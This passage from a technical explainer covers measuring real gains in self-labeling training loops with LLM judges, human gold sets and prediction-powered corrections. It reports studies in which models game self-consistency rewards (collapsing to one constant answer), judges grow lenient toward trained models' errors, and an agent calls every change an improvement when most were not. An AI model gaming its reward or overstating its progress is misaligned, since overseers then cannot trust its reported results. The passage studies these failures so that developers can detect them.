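Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three judges. On the training prompts, each judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of the criteria. Measured against the experts' judgments, rejecting only when all three judges agreed was no more accurate than using Claude Opus 4.6 alone. The two comparisons used different answers and measures, so we can't calculate ρ from them. But both results are consistent with a panel whose members mostly make the same mistakes.

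The formula also covers only errors that vary from answer to answer. If all nine judges overrate long answers by an average of 5 points, so does the panel, whatever the value of n<sub>eff</sub>. This shared bias is the larger danger in a self-labeling loop, because training can make the overrated feature more common.

#### What unanimity adds

Unanimity among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks, even though requiring it seems safer than taking an average. By one estimate from September 2026, a unanimous verdict from ten judges provides about as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, whether the answer is good or bad. One approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is good by 4 (0.8/0.2). Ten independent approvals would multiply them by about a million (4<sup>10</sup>), but 3.5 would multiply them by only 128 (4<sup>3.5</sup>).

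A factor of 128 would still be strong evidence about an ordinary answer, but training can weaken that evidence by making the errors that judges accept more common. After training in the mildest run of Zhou's self-play loop, unanimous approval from a panel of three multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by only about 1.2. An estimate of a panel's reliability made before training may therefore be far too high for the trained model's answers.

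#### Using several judges for training

Some developers also use a panel to produce the training reward. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately with each of five judges, using the same rubrics. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, up from 0.257 before training. The choice of judge therefore changed the score by up to 0.043, about half the largest gain from training (0.082).

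Averaging two judges' ratings worked less well than using the better judge alone. The resulting model scored 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the only judge, 0.338 with DeepSeek-V3.1 and 0.307 with the average of their ratings. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the two judges disagreed most. The highest score, 0.364, came from pairing DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, giving more weight to the more confident judge and again ignoring answers on which the two strongly disagreed.

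GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench answers and had also been a training judge for the best method. To check for circularity, the researchers had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family, regrade the saved answers. The best method still came first, and the ranking of the others was similar. Because the answers were the same, this regrading isolated the change of judge, which the check in *Autorubric* did not. The researchers had also chosen the disagreement threshold using HealthBench prompts, another source of optimistic bias that regrading could not correct.

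Ignoring disagreements removes answers that mislead only one judge, but an answer that misleads both stays in the training data with a high reward. The researchers point out that the filter can also discard an answer when one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed.

### Pulling judges toward their consensus

Another approach, Unsupervised Debiasing Alignment (UDA), adjusts the ratings that different judges give to a set of models so that the judges disagree less. It uses no human labels and treats the judges' consensus as a stand-in for the truth.

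Suppose three judges overrate a loop's latest model by 12, 10 and 2 points, for an average bias of 8. Moving every judge's score to the panel's average removes their disagreement and gives each judge a bias of 8. The first two judges become more accurate, but the best judge's bias rises from 2 to 8. The panel's average score doesn't change, so a developer who was already averaging the judges gets the same estimate, which now looks more certain than it is.

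More generally, let judge i have bias B + d<sub>i</sub>, where B is the average bias of the panel and d<sub>i</sub> is that judge's departure from it. Moving each judge a fraction λ of the way to the consensus changes the bias to

B + (1 − λ)d<sub>i</sub>

The adjustment shrinks d<sub>i</sub> and leaves B unchanged, so it works best on biases that differ between judges, such as self-preference. If one judge overrates its own model by 9 points and two unrelated judges rate that model accurately, the consensus is 3 points too high, and the biased judge's error falls by 6 points. The adjustment does not reduce a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long or complete-looking answers.

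In Li and colleagues' study of preference leakage, GPT-4o and Llama both overrated the same student model compared with a small sample of human votes, and Llama overrated it more. Bringing GPT-4o's verdict closer to Llama's would have moved it further from the human result.

In a self-labeling loop, consensus methods can also hide the gap between judges' scores that the two-judge protocol relies on as a warning. Suppose the training judge's bias grows by 12 points while an independent judge's stays at zero. The gap widens by 12 points, so the developer can see that something is wrong. Moving both judges' scores to their average removes the gap but leaves both scores inflated by 6 points. A developer should therefore keep each judge's original scores and check how they diverge before combining them.

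## Scoring the loop with a held-out human gold set

A panel of judges cannot reveal a bias that all its members share. To find a shared bias, a developer needs trusted labels from outside the loop. For open-ended tasks such as essays or advice, those labels have to come from people. Human labels are expensive, so the hard part is measuring a gain reliably with a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

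### Building the gold set

The developer should draw the gold prompts at random before the first round, from the same source as the prompts the model will receive in use. A later draw could favor prompts on which the loop already looks good. The developer should then keep the gold prompts out of training and model selection, including the decision of when to stop.

People need to write the answer key for a math problem only once, because a program can then use it to mark the answers from every later round. An essay has no key, and a rating of the first model's essay doesn't measure the quality of the fifth model's essay on the same prompt, so people have to rate new outputs every round. Old ratings also don't cover new kinds of error, such as the long, well-formatted mistakes that a model may learn to make later. Relevance labels for search are partly reusable. A label stays valid for every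 system that returns the same passage, but a new system may return passages that nobody has labeled.

Raters should not know which round produced an answer, because those who expect progress may grade later rounds higher. For *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) had 47 business experts write 413 problems and grade six models' answers. The researchers removed the models' names and shuffled the answers to each problem.

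A developer should also give every rater answers from a mix of rounds. Most of the EuroExec experts gave average scores between 3.5 and 4.0 out of 5, a wider range than the 0.23 points separating the two best models. If strict raters graded the first round and lenient ones graded the fifth, the change of raters could look like progress. Each later session should therefore include some first-round answers.

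The sample sent to people has to include outputs on which two automatic judges agree, not only those on which they disagree. Reviewing only disagreements takes less effort, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against it because it misses mistakes that the judge and another automated component both make. A self-labeling loop can reinforce those shared mistakes.

The gold labels also have to actually come from humans. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), experts scored only 15 of the 54 code directories used as ground truth, and a model calibrated against those experts labeled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

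*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a working system that collects fresh human labels every week. The team draws about 300 new explanations, favoring newer catalog items, and at least three people rate them. The judge passes if its performance is no more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This rule allows for difficult items, but it also makes the test easier to pass whenever the raters disagree more, for whatever reason.

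### High correlation with exaggerated differences

A developer might use the human labels only to validate the judge, and let it score everything else if its scores correlate well with people's. EuroExec shows how this can go wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the same answers as the experts, using the same five-quality rubric and the same checklists of requirements. Its ranking of the answers agreed with an individual expert's more closely than two experts' rankings agreed with each other (Kendall's tau of 0.47 to 0.51, against 0.34 to 0.43). These are the average scores for four of the six models:

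| Model | Rubric, experts | Rubric, judge | Checklist, experts | Checklist, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |
| Best minus worst | 1.10 | 1.82 | 24.1 points | 33.8 points |

The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, but its gap between the best and worst was 65% larger on the rubric and 40% larger on the checklist. If Mistral Large were a loop's first model and Fable 5 its latest, the judge's rubric scores would show a gain of 1.82 points, while the experts' would show 1.10. On the checklist, the judge scored both models lower than the experts did, but the gap was still larger because it underrated the weaker model far more.

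Correlation can't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. A judge whose scores always moved 1.65 times as far as the experts' would correlate with them perfectly but overstate every gain by 65%.

Arnal and colleagues attribute the judge's high agreement with individual experts to its more widely spread scores. But Kendall's tau depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching the scale would not change it. The agreement more likely arises because the judge applies one standard throughout, while the experts' standards differ slightly. The study tested a single judge on models from different developers, so a developer could not apply its 65% figure as a correction to a self-labeling loop.

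### The corrected gain

Human labels are more useful for measuring how far the judge's error has changed. Suppose the judge scores a large number of outputs from the first round and from round t, and people rate a random few from each. Let d be the average human score minus the average judge score on the rated outputs. Then

corrected gain = (J<sub>t</sub> − J<sub>1</sub>) + (d<sub>t</sub> − d<sub>1</sub>)

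Because d estimates the judge's bias b with its sign reversed, this is the identity from the first section rearranged. In that section's example, d falls 12 points, from −5 to −17, so the corrected gain is 15 − 12 = 3 points.

The calculation is a simple case of *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), a statistical method that combines a few trusted labels with many model predictions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) explain in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the estimate for a single model is unbiased even if the judge is biased. The random gold sample measures the judge's average error, and the calculation removes it. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, applied the method to the difference between two systems that answer the same prompts, which is what a developer needs to estimate when comparing two rounds.

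#### The standard error

For each prompt, let F be the judge's score for the later model minus its score for the earlier one, and let H be the same difference in human scores. The judge alone scores N prompts, and both the judge and people score n others. The corrected gain is the average of F over the N prompts plus the average of H − F over the n. The two averages come from separate prompts, so their variances add:

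SE² = Var(F)/N + Var(H − F)/n

Judge scores are easy to generate, so N can be large enough to make the first term negligible. The number of human labels then determines the precision.

Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, with Var(F) = 0.25, Var(H) = 0.30 and Var(H − F) = 0.36. With 10,000 judge-only prompts and 400 gold prompts, the standard error is √(0.000025 + 0.0009) = 0.030, or 3.0 points. A 95% interval around a corrected gain of 3 points runs from about −3 to 9, so the developer can reject the judge's estimate of a 15-point gain but can't tell whether the model has improved.

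The human labels would have been more precise without the judge, with a standard error of √(0.30/400), or 2.7 points. In this example F and H have a correlation of only 0.35, so subtracting the judge's scores adds more noise than it removes. To prevent this, Gao and colleagues multiply the judge's scores by a weight λ, following an improved version of PPI. Writing each average with a bar and a subscript for its set of prompts, the estimate becomes

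corrected gain = H̄<sub>n</sub> + λ(F̄<sub>N</sub> − F̄<sub>n</sub>)

In this form, the estimate starts with the gain that people found on the 400 gold prompts. The judge's scores only adjust for luck in the choice of those prompts. If the scores show a larger gain on the other 10,000 prompts than on the gold ones, the model probably improved less than usual on the gold prompts, and the estimate moves up.

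The weight with the smallest standard error is

λ = Cov(H, F) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(F)]

which is 0.37 here and lowers the standard error to 2.6 points. A useless judge gets a weight of zero. With the ideal weight the judge can therefore never make the estimate less precise, although in practice the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few labels.

Gao and colleagues tested the method on six translation datasets. Intervals that used only scores from GEMBA, a metric based on a language model, contained the true difference about 30% of the time instead of the intended 95%. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human labels alone. But the usual significance test could produce too many false gains when there were few human labels. A permutation test, which compares the result with those obtained by randomly reversing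 the signs of the differences, was more reliable.

### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose people mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and the two rounds answer different prompts. To detect a gain of δ in a pass rate near p, the number of labels per round is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of size δ. For a 5-point gain near 50%, n is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 labels per round. Because δ is squared, detecting a 2.5-point gain would take four times as many.

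If both models answer the same prompts, differences in difficulty between prompts no longer add noise. Let c be the share of prompts on which the human verdict changes between rounds. The variance of the difference is c − δ², which gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (c − δ²) / δ²

Detecting the same 5-point gain takes about 930 labels per round if the verdict changes on 30% of prompts, and about 620 if it changes on 20%. In Gao and colleagues' translation data, giving each system separate inputs increased the variance of the human-only estimate by 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

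Grading six long answers for EuroExec took an expert about five hours, or 50 minutes per answer. At that rate, two rounds of 1,570 labels each would take about 2,600 hours, and two rounds of 930 would take about 1,550 hours. Graded scores can reduce the number of labels needed, because they distinguish between answers that would both pass. On EuroExec's five-point rubric, a typical random sample of 100 shared questions separated every pair of neighboring models at p < 0.01, including the closest pair, which differed by 0.13 points. Two experts graded each answer, so 100 questions required 200 ratings per model.

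### How many labels a judge can save

When judge scores are almost unlimited, the fraction of human labels saved is approximately ρ², the squared correlation between H and F. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives the same rule for a single average and finds it less accurate with fewer than 20 labels. A correlation of 0.5 saves about 25% of the labels, reducing 930 per round to about 700. For a gain, the relevant correlation is between *changes* in score. A judge that separates good answers from terrible ones may still be poor at detecting small improvements on the same prompt.

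Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how many human labels a judge can save in evaluating a single model with pass-or-fail verdicts. If the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed one half. No unbiased method using a random gold sample can then save more than half the labels, however many outputs the judge scores.

Take a model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and a judge whose verdict is right on 90 of the answers. The judge makes as many mistakes as there are wrong answers to find. How much it helps depends on which mistakes it makes:

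| Judge's 10 mistakes | ρ² | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects 10 correct answers, misses no wrong ones | 0.44 | 44% |
| Rejects 5 correct answers, misses 5 wrong ones | 0.20 | 20% |
| Misses all 10 wrong answers by accepting everything | No correlation | None |

All three judges agree with the truth 90% of the time, so agreement alone doesn't show how useful a judge is or rule out a large bias. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 85% agreement can be wrong about a model's score by up to 15 points in either direction. If the bias went from one extreme to the other between rounds, the measured gain would be wrong by 30 points. Agreement can be much lower on open-ended chat. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons.

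The limit is likely to apply late in a successful loop, when the model should have overtaken its judge. In tests on MMLU and on MT-Bench conversations, pass-or-fail verdicts could save less than half of the gold labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Savings can be larger where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can save up to three-quarters of the gold labels. The theorem also covers poorly instructed crowdworkers, whose labels can be biased in the same way as a judge's.

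Grouping outputs by judge score is simpler than a prediction-powered correction and may capture most of its benefit. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten groups by judge score, collected human labels from each group in proportion to its size, and weighted each group's average label by the same proportion. Adding the best fixed version of a prediction-powered correction reduced the mean squared error by only 1% to 5%, because the grouping had already used most of the information in the judge's scores. To measure a gain, a developer could group the prompts by the change in the judge's score.

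Liu and colleagues found that collecting fewer human labels where the judge was confident sometimes increased the error, because human verdicts varied even when its confidence was high. They also tested designs in which early labels determined where to collect later ones. On one dataset, the ordinary 95% intervals from such a design contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for evaluating AI assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results.

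### Correcting a pass rate with the judge's error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a different correction for pass-or-fail verdicts. Let q<sub>1</sub> be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and q<sub>0</sub> the share of wrong answers that it rejects. With p as the judge's pass rate, solving the earlier pass-rate formula for the true accuracy θ gives

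θ = (p + q<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Before training, the judge in Zhou's self-play loop had a p of 0.716, a q<sub>1</sub> of 0.964 and a q<sub>0</sub> of 0.349. The formula estimates accuracy at 0.065 / 0.313, or 20.8%, close to the true accuracy of 20.9%.

Lee and colleagues also argue that developers should report an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. In their simulations, intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected ones did about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals can be wide. For six models on Chatbot Arena, they spanned 18 to 27 points, too wide to detect a 5-point gain.

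One of their examples makes the method seem to need fewer human labels than it usually does. For a judge with q<sub>0</sub> = 0.7 and q<sub>1</sub> = 0.9, they report that about 200 human labels give an interval narrower than 10 points when the pass rate is 30%. But at that pass rate the formula puts the accuracy at zero, and the interval is narrower because it cannot extend below zero. At an accuracy of 50%, their variance formula implies that a 10-point interval requires about 640 labels, split equally between correct and wrong answers. About 380 human ratings, without any judge, would give an interval of the same width.

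At 50% accuracy, this correction beats human labels alone only if the judge is right more than about 85% of the time on both correct and wrong answers. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met their condition, but GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval.

The correction remains valid when the model's accuracy changes, as long as the error rates q<sub>0</sub> and q<sub>1</sub> stay the same. A developer could then label outputs once and reuse the rates in every later round. But training in a self-labeling loop can change those rates.

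### Why a first-round correction fails later

When the error rates are held fixed, the formula divides every measured gain by q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1. In Zhou's loop, the pass rate rose by 22 points. Dividing by the first-round value of 0.313 turns this into a gain of 71 points and raises the "corrected" accuracy to 92%, when the true accuracy was 20.2%. The old correction fails because the judge had begun to accept far more of the wrong answers, and the formula counts the extra acceptances as correct answers. Subtracting the first-round bias of 50.7 points from both scores would produce a smaller error, but would still leave the false gain of 22 points.

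Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested the same shortcut on two different models instead of two rounds. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. These are the estimated differences under two judges:

| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rates | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
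| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Weighted PPI with separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made the result much worse than no correction, because both judges were far better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Estimating the rates separately for each model avoided a confident wrong answer, but the 95% intervals were about 100 points wide. Weighted PPI was the only method to find the right winner. It still overstated the lead by about 9 or 10 points, and with Mistral Large its interval excluded the true difference. PPI is unbiased across many random gold sets, but the estimate from any one set can be far off by chance.

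Fiedler recommends reporting q<sub>0</sub> + q<sub>1</sub> − 1 for each model, and the difference between models with an interval. A value near zero means the judge barely distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones, and a clear difference means the models can't share a correction. A shared correction can still be wrong when there is no clear difference. On mathematics questions the difference was not statistically significant, yet the shared correction put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind when the two models were practically tied.

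Corrections carry over better when the outputs stay similar. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a correction fitted to 600 answers removed nearly all of a cheap judge's average bias on the next 600 from the same dataset, though the reference was a stronger judge, not people. According to *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), this works only if the labeled items come from the same distribution as the items to be corrected and neither the judge nor the raters change in the meantime. Training is meant to change the model's outputs, so each round can break the first condition even if the judge stays frozen.

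### When the human labels are wrong

Human raters often disagree. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) had 151 people rate models' answers for qualities such as caution and verbosity. The raters agreed only modestly on individual answers, with intraclass correlations of 0.18 to 0.43, where 1 means perfect consistency.

Random disagreement makes the estimated gain less precise but doesn't bias it. Suppose a developer can afford L ratings per round and collects k for each answer, with the same prompts in both rounds. Let σ<sub>p</sub>² be the variance of the true gain between prompts and σ<sub>r</sub>² the variance that the raters add to the gain when one person rates each answer. The variance of the average gain is

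(kσ<sub>p</sub>² + σ<sub>r</sub>²) / L

This is smallest when k = 1, so one rating for each of 900 answers is more informative than three for each of 300. Some answers still need two ratings to show how much the raters disagree.

Rater errors that change with the model are more serious, because collecting more labels only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value. Suppose 40% of answers are wrong in each round, but the later model's wrong answers are more persuasive, so raters accept 30% of them instead of 10%. The human pass rate then rises by 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 points with no improvement in accuracy. In Zhou's loop, training made wrong answers more convincing to judge models that weren't used in the training, and the same tidy errors might also convince people in a hurry.

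Like Zhou's improved judge, raters can protect themselves by working out their own answer before reading the model's. A developer can also mix in problems whose answer key is hidden from the raters. If raters accept more wrong answers to these problems in later rounds, the human-rated gain on the other prompts is suspect.

Raters who use AI can bring the judge's errors into the gold set. Suppose they copy the judge's verdict on a random 30% of the outputs. The human-minus-judge difference on those outputs is zero, so the correction removes only 70% of the growth in bias. In the example with a true gain of 3 points and 12 of added bias, the corrected gain would be 3 + 0.3 × 12 = 6.6 points. If the raters copied every verdict, the corrected gain would be 15 points, the same as the judge's original figure. The differences between human and judge scores would also vary less, so the inflated result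 could look more precise. Using a chatbot from another family would cause the same problem wherever it made the same mistakes as the judge.

Even an accurate gold set can mislead if a developer reuses it to choose between checkpoints, because the highest score may partly reflect luck, as in *Autorubric*. Suppose a developer compares ten equally good checkpoints, each with 400 pass-or-fail labels and a pass rate near 50%. Each score has a standard error of 2.5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will be about 3.8 points too high on average. Testing every checkpoint on the same prompts makes the errors more alike, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The final score should come from a part of the gold set that the developer hasn't used for any earlier decision.

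## Telling self-correction from shared drift

A gold set shows whether a model has improved so far. A developer deciding whether to run more rounds also needs to know why the judge's scores are rising. In *self-correction*, errors measured against the gold labels decrease from round to round. In *shared drift*, the model and the judge agree more and more, but neither gets closer to the gold labels. The judge's scores can rise the same way in both cases.

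### Two loops with the same judge curve

As an illustration, suppose one number describes a model's answers, such as how much detail they contain. The true ideal is 10, but the judge's ideal is 8. Each round of training moves the model halfway from its current position to the judge's ideal. These are the results over four measurements, for three starting points:

| Start | Distance from the judge's ideal | True error |
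|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | 10, 6, 4, 3 |
| 5.5 | 2.5, 1.25, 0.6, 0.3 | 4.5, 3.25, 2.6, 2.3 |
| 10.5 | 2.5, 1.25, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.75, 1.4, 1.7 |

The judge's scores rise steadily in every loop. They don't distinguish the last two loops, although one model is getting better and the other worse.

All three models end up with a true error of 2, which is the judge's error. A single loop can also change from self-correction to drift. A model that starts at 14 passes the true ideal on its way to 8, so its true error falls from 4 to 1 to 0.5, then rises to 1.25.

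Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, proved a more general version of this result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. They made four main assumptions:

- One true set of weights produces the real data, apart from random noise.
- A verifier, which plays the part of the judge, has its own best guess at the weights, θ<sub>c</sub>. It also has a range around that guess that it considers plausible, and the true weights lie within the range.
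- In each round, the current model generates data, the verifier accepts the points that are close enough to its own predictions, and the next model learns only from the accepted points.
- The verifier never changes.

Let θ<sub>k</sub> be the model's weights after k rounds. For a suitable choice of inputs, there is a constant ρ between 0 and 1 such that

E‖θ<sub>k</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² ≤ ρ<sup>2k</sup> E‖θ<sub>0</sub> − θ<sub>c</sub>‖² + noise

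The noise term vanishes if the number of accepted points keeps growing. The model then converges on the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong. A stricter verifier makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate. In the toy model, ρ is one half and there is no noise.

A biased verifier can still help at first. The original model learned from limited data, so its weights are partly wrong by chance, and filtering removes some of that error. The model improves as long as this benefit outweighs the verifier's bias. Early gains from a mildly biased verifier therefore level off or reverse, while a strongly biased one makes the model worse. Good early results don't show which kind of verifier a developer has.

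Yi and colleagues found similar behavior in an image generator that started from 500 handwritten digits. With a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generated digits improved quickly and then leveled off, while weaker verifiers led to an earlier plateau or worse images. Their language experiment is less informative about biased judges because the filter compared each summary with a human-written reference. The theory also assumes a fixed verifier and a single correct answer to converge on, but many self-labeling loops update the judge, and open-ended tasks may have many good answers.

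A real loop has produced nearly the same pair of curves. In Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *RecurSE*, the model in training was itself a judge, which decided whether answers met written criteria. A copy of the current model then graded the judge's reasoning, and that grade was the only reward. The researchers tried two formats for the grade and compared the judge's verdicts with human-verified labels between steps 10 and 100:

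| Format of the grade | Reward | Accuracy | Share of "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, like the judge's verdicts | 0.465 → 0.698 | 0.729 → 0.730 | 0.730 → 0.791 |
| A score from 0 to 4 | 0.484 → 0.656 | 0.724 → 0.787 | 0.707 → 0.695 |

The reward rose more in the loop where the model learned nothing. The researchers attribute this to the judge and its copy having the same weights, so that training that made "yes" more likely in the verdicts also made it more likely in the grades. Using a score from 0 to 4 removed that link.

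### Consistency and correctness

Some loops have no separate judge and reward a model for agreeing with itself. This often works at first because a model's most common answer is more likely to be right than a single answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each math problem 32 times and gave each answer a reward of 1 if it matched the most common one and 0 if it didn't.

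When trained on 17,398 difficult problems, the self-labeling model at first improved on separate competition problems about as fast as a control trained on the correct answers. Accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about three-quarters of the control's final accuracy. Then the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed, while the control kept improving. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. Giving the same answer every time earns the full reward because the answers always agree with each other.

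A loop can be highly consistent without having collapsed. When the researchers trained the model on just the 30 problems of a competition exam, it also settled on a single answer to nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that with so few problems, the model's answers soon became consistent on all of them, which left nothing more to learn from the reward.

Taking the votes from the original model and keeping them fixed made training much more stable, with similar accuracy. Yue and Vance had good results with a similar method on short factual questions. When at least 20 of a model's sampled answers agreed, that answer became the key for the question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average across model-dataset pairs, students trained this way scored only 0.2 points below those trained on the real answer key. The exception was Qwen on one trivia dataset,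 where its sampled answers often agreed on a wrong answer and it scored 3.4 points below. Raising the threshold from 20 to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires correct answers to check against.

### A model that judged its own moral arguments

Consistency can also mean giving the same verdict when irrelevant details change, such as the order of the options. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether a loop that improves this kind of consistency also improves moral judgment. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, trained a small Gemma 4 model with about 4 billion effective parameters:

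1. They took 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A logic program had checked that no action could fulfill both of the duties in conflict.
2. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from each of five ethical viewpoints, such as utilitarianism.
3. The same model compared every pair of arguments in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie.
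4. Training made the arguments with the best results more probable. The judge shared the model's weights, so it changed at every step.

The judge seemed reliable before training. On 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time when it gave a clear verdict. A 31-billion-parameter Gemma model did little better, at 80.4%. On the pairs where people had the strongest preferences, the small judge agreed with them 93.3% of the time. But it gave no clear verdict on a third of all pairs, compared with 10.7% for the larger model.

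The researchers then tested the trained model on moral questions that had played no part in training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous scenario changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Reply accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Chooses the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

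The model became more decisive and much less sensitive to order, but its judgment did not improve on any of the last three measures. Fable accuracy fell by 3.1 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 4.8. The model's arguments changed mostly in style. They used "because" less often and used "must" and "should", the features most strongly associated with the reward, far more often.

The new consistency did not extend to the model's own judging. On the human-written arguments, its preference now changed with the order of presentation for 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9%. When it gave a clear verdict, it agreed with people as often as before, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would have missed the increased sensitivity to order.

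Consistency was also easy to produce without training. Putting four well-chosen examples in the original model's prompt cut order-dependent verdicts to 2.1%, and arbitrary examples cut them to 4.3%. The well-chosen examples also made the model accept the user's framing in 29.0% of its replies.

The model itself had scored the replies for indirect advice and acceptance of the user's framing, so the researchers had a frozen copy of the larger Gemma model score the same replies. Both sets of scores showed advice becoming more direct and the model accepting the user's framing more often, but they agreed only on the direction of these changes. The larger model scored the original model as accepting the user's framing in 54.3% of its replies, compared with 5.2% in the model's own scoring. The two judges are related, since they belong to the same model family, and nobody checked either judge's scores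 on these measures against human ones. The other three measures in the table need no judge, so the main finding doesn't depend on this comparison.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues list several limits. They trained one size of model and ran each version once, although two variants of the method showed the same split between consistency and judgment. They never trained against a fixed judge, so they can't tell whether self-judging caused the change in style or any reward for good arguments would have done so. No person rated the trained model's arguments, which could have improved while fable accuracy fell, so the study can't show whether the loop drifted on the task it was training. It does show that greater consistency is not evidence of better moral judgment.

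### Whether an accurate judge is enough

*S³Gym* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance, provides evidence against relying on tests of the judge, instead of the model, to recognize self-correction. Seven models played seven text-based games, including versions of Tetris and Minesweeper, and scored each of their own moves. A program recorded the true rewards without showing them to the models. Each model then used its scored experience, either in full or as a summary, to play later games.

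Across 98 runs and 116,117 moves, the models' accuracy in judging moves had almost no relation to how much they improved by the next test. The correlation was −0.010 for recognizing whether a move earned a reward and −0.018 for estimating the size of the reward. Over whole runs, models that recognized rewarded moves more accurately improved slightly less (r = −0.23).

These correlations probably understate the value of good judging. Each test had only three games, so chance had a large effect on the measured improvement, which pushes any correlation toward zero. Many moves also earned nothing, so a model could judge most moves correctly without identifying the useful ones. The benchmark still shows that a model can judge a move correctly and fail to use those judgments to improve its strategy. Some summaries included sensible advice, such as defending threatened lanes, but it was too general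 to help with the next move.

The main experiments left the models' weights unchanged, but in a separate test the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on its own scored games for 19 rounds. Its score in a game of trust rose from 0 to as high as 30, but its score in *Plants vs. Zombies* fell from 23 to 6 after the first round and stayed there. Its scores in three other games stayed at zero. A gain on one task is therefore weak evidence that the same loop is working on another.

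A capable judge may also lack the information it needs. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an AI agent make repeated changes and measured their effects with simulated users that the agent could not access. The agent called its change an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the changes had no effect or made things worse. A strong judge read the full text, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, yet 44% of the changes it accepted were harmful. The same judge made no such mistakes when success could be checked from the text itself. The experiment is a small pilot with one agent, but its result applies to any judge that must predict an outcome it can't observe.

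### Scoring every round with the first judge and the updated one

When a loop updates its judge, a rising score can come from better answers or from a more generous judge. To separate the two, a developer can save the first judge and have both versions score the same answers in every round. Let J<sub>1</sub> be the first judge, J<sub>t</sub> the updated one, and A<sub>1</sub> and A<sub>t</sub> the first and latest answers. Then

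J<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t</sub>) − J<sub>1</sub>(A<sub>1</sub>) = [J<sub>1</sub>(A<sub>t</sub>) − J<sub>1</sub>(A<sub>1</sub>)] + [J<sub>t</sub>(A<sub>t</sub>) − J<sub>1</sub>(A<sub>t</sub>)]

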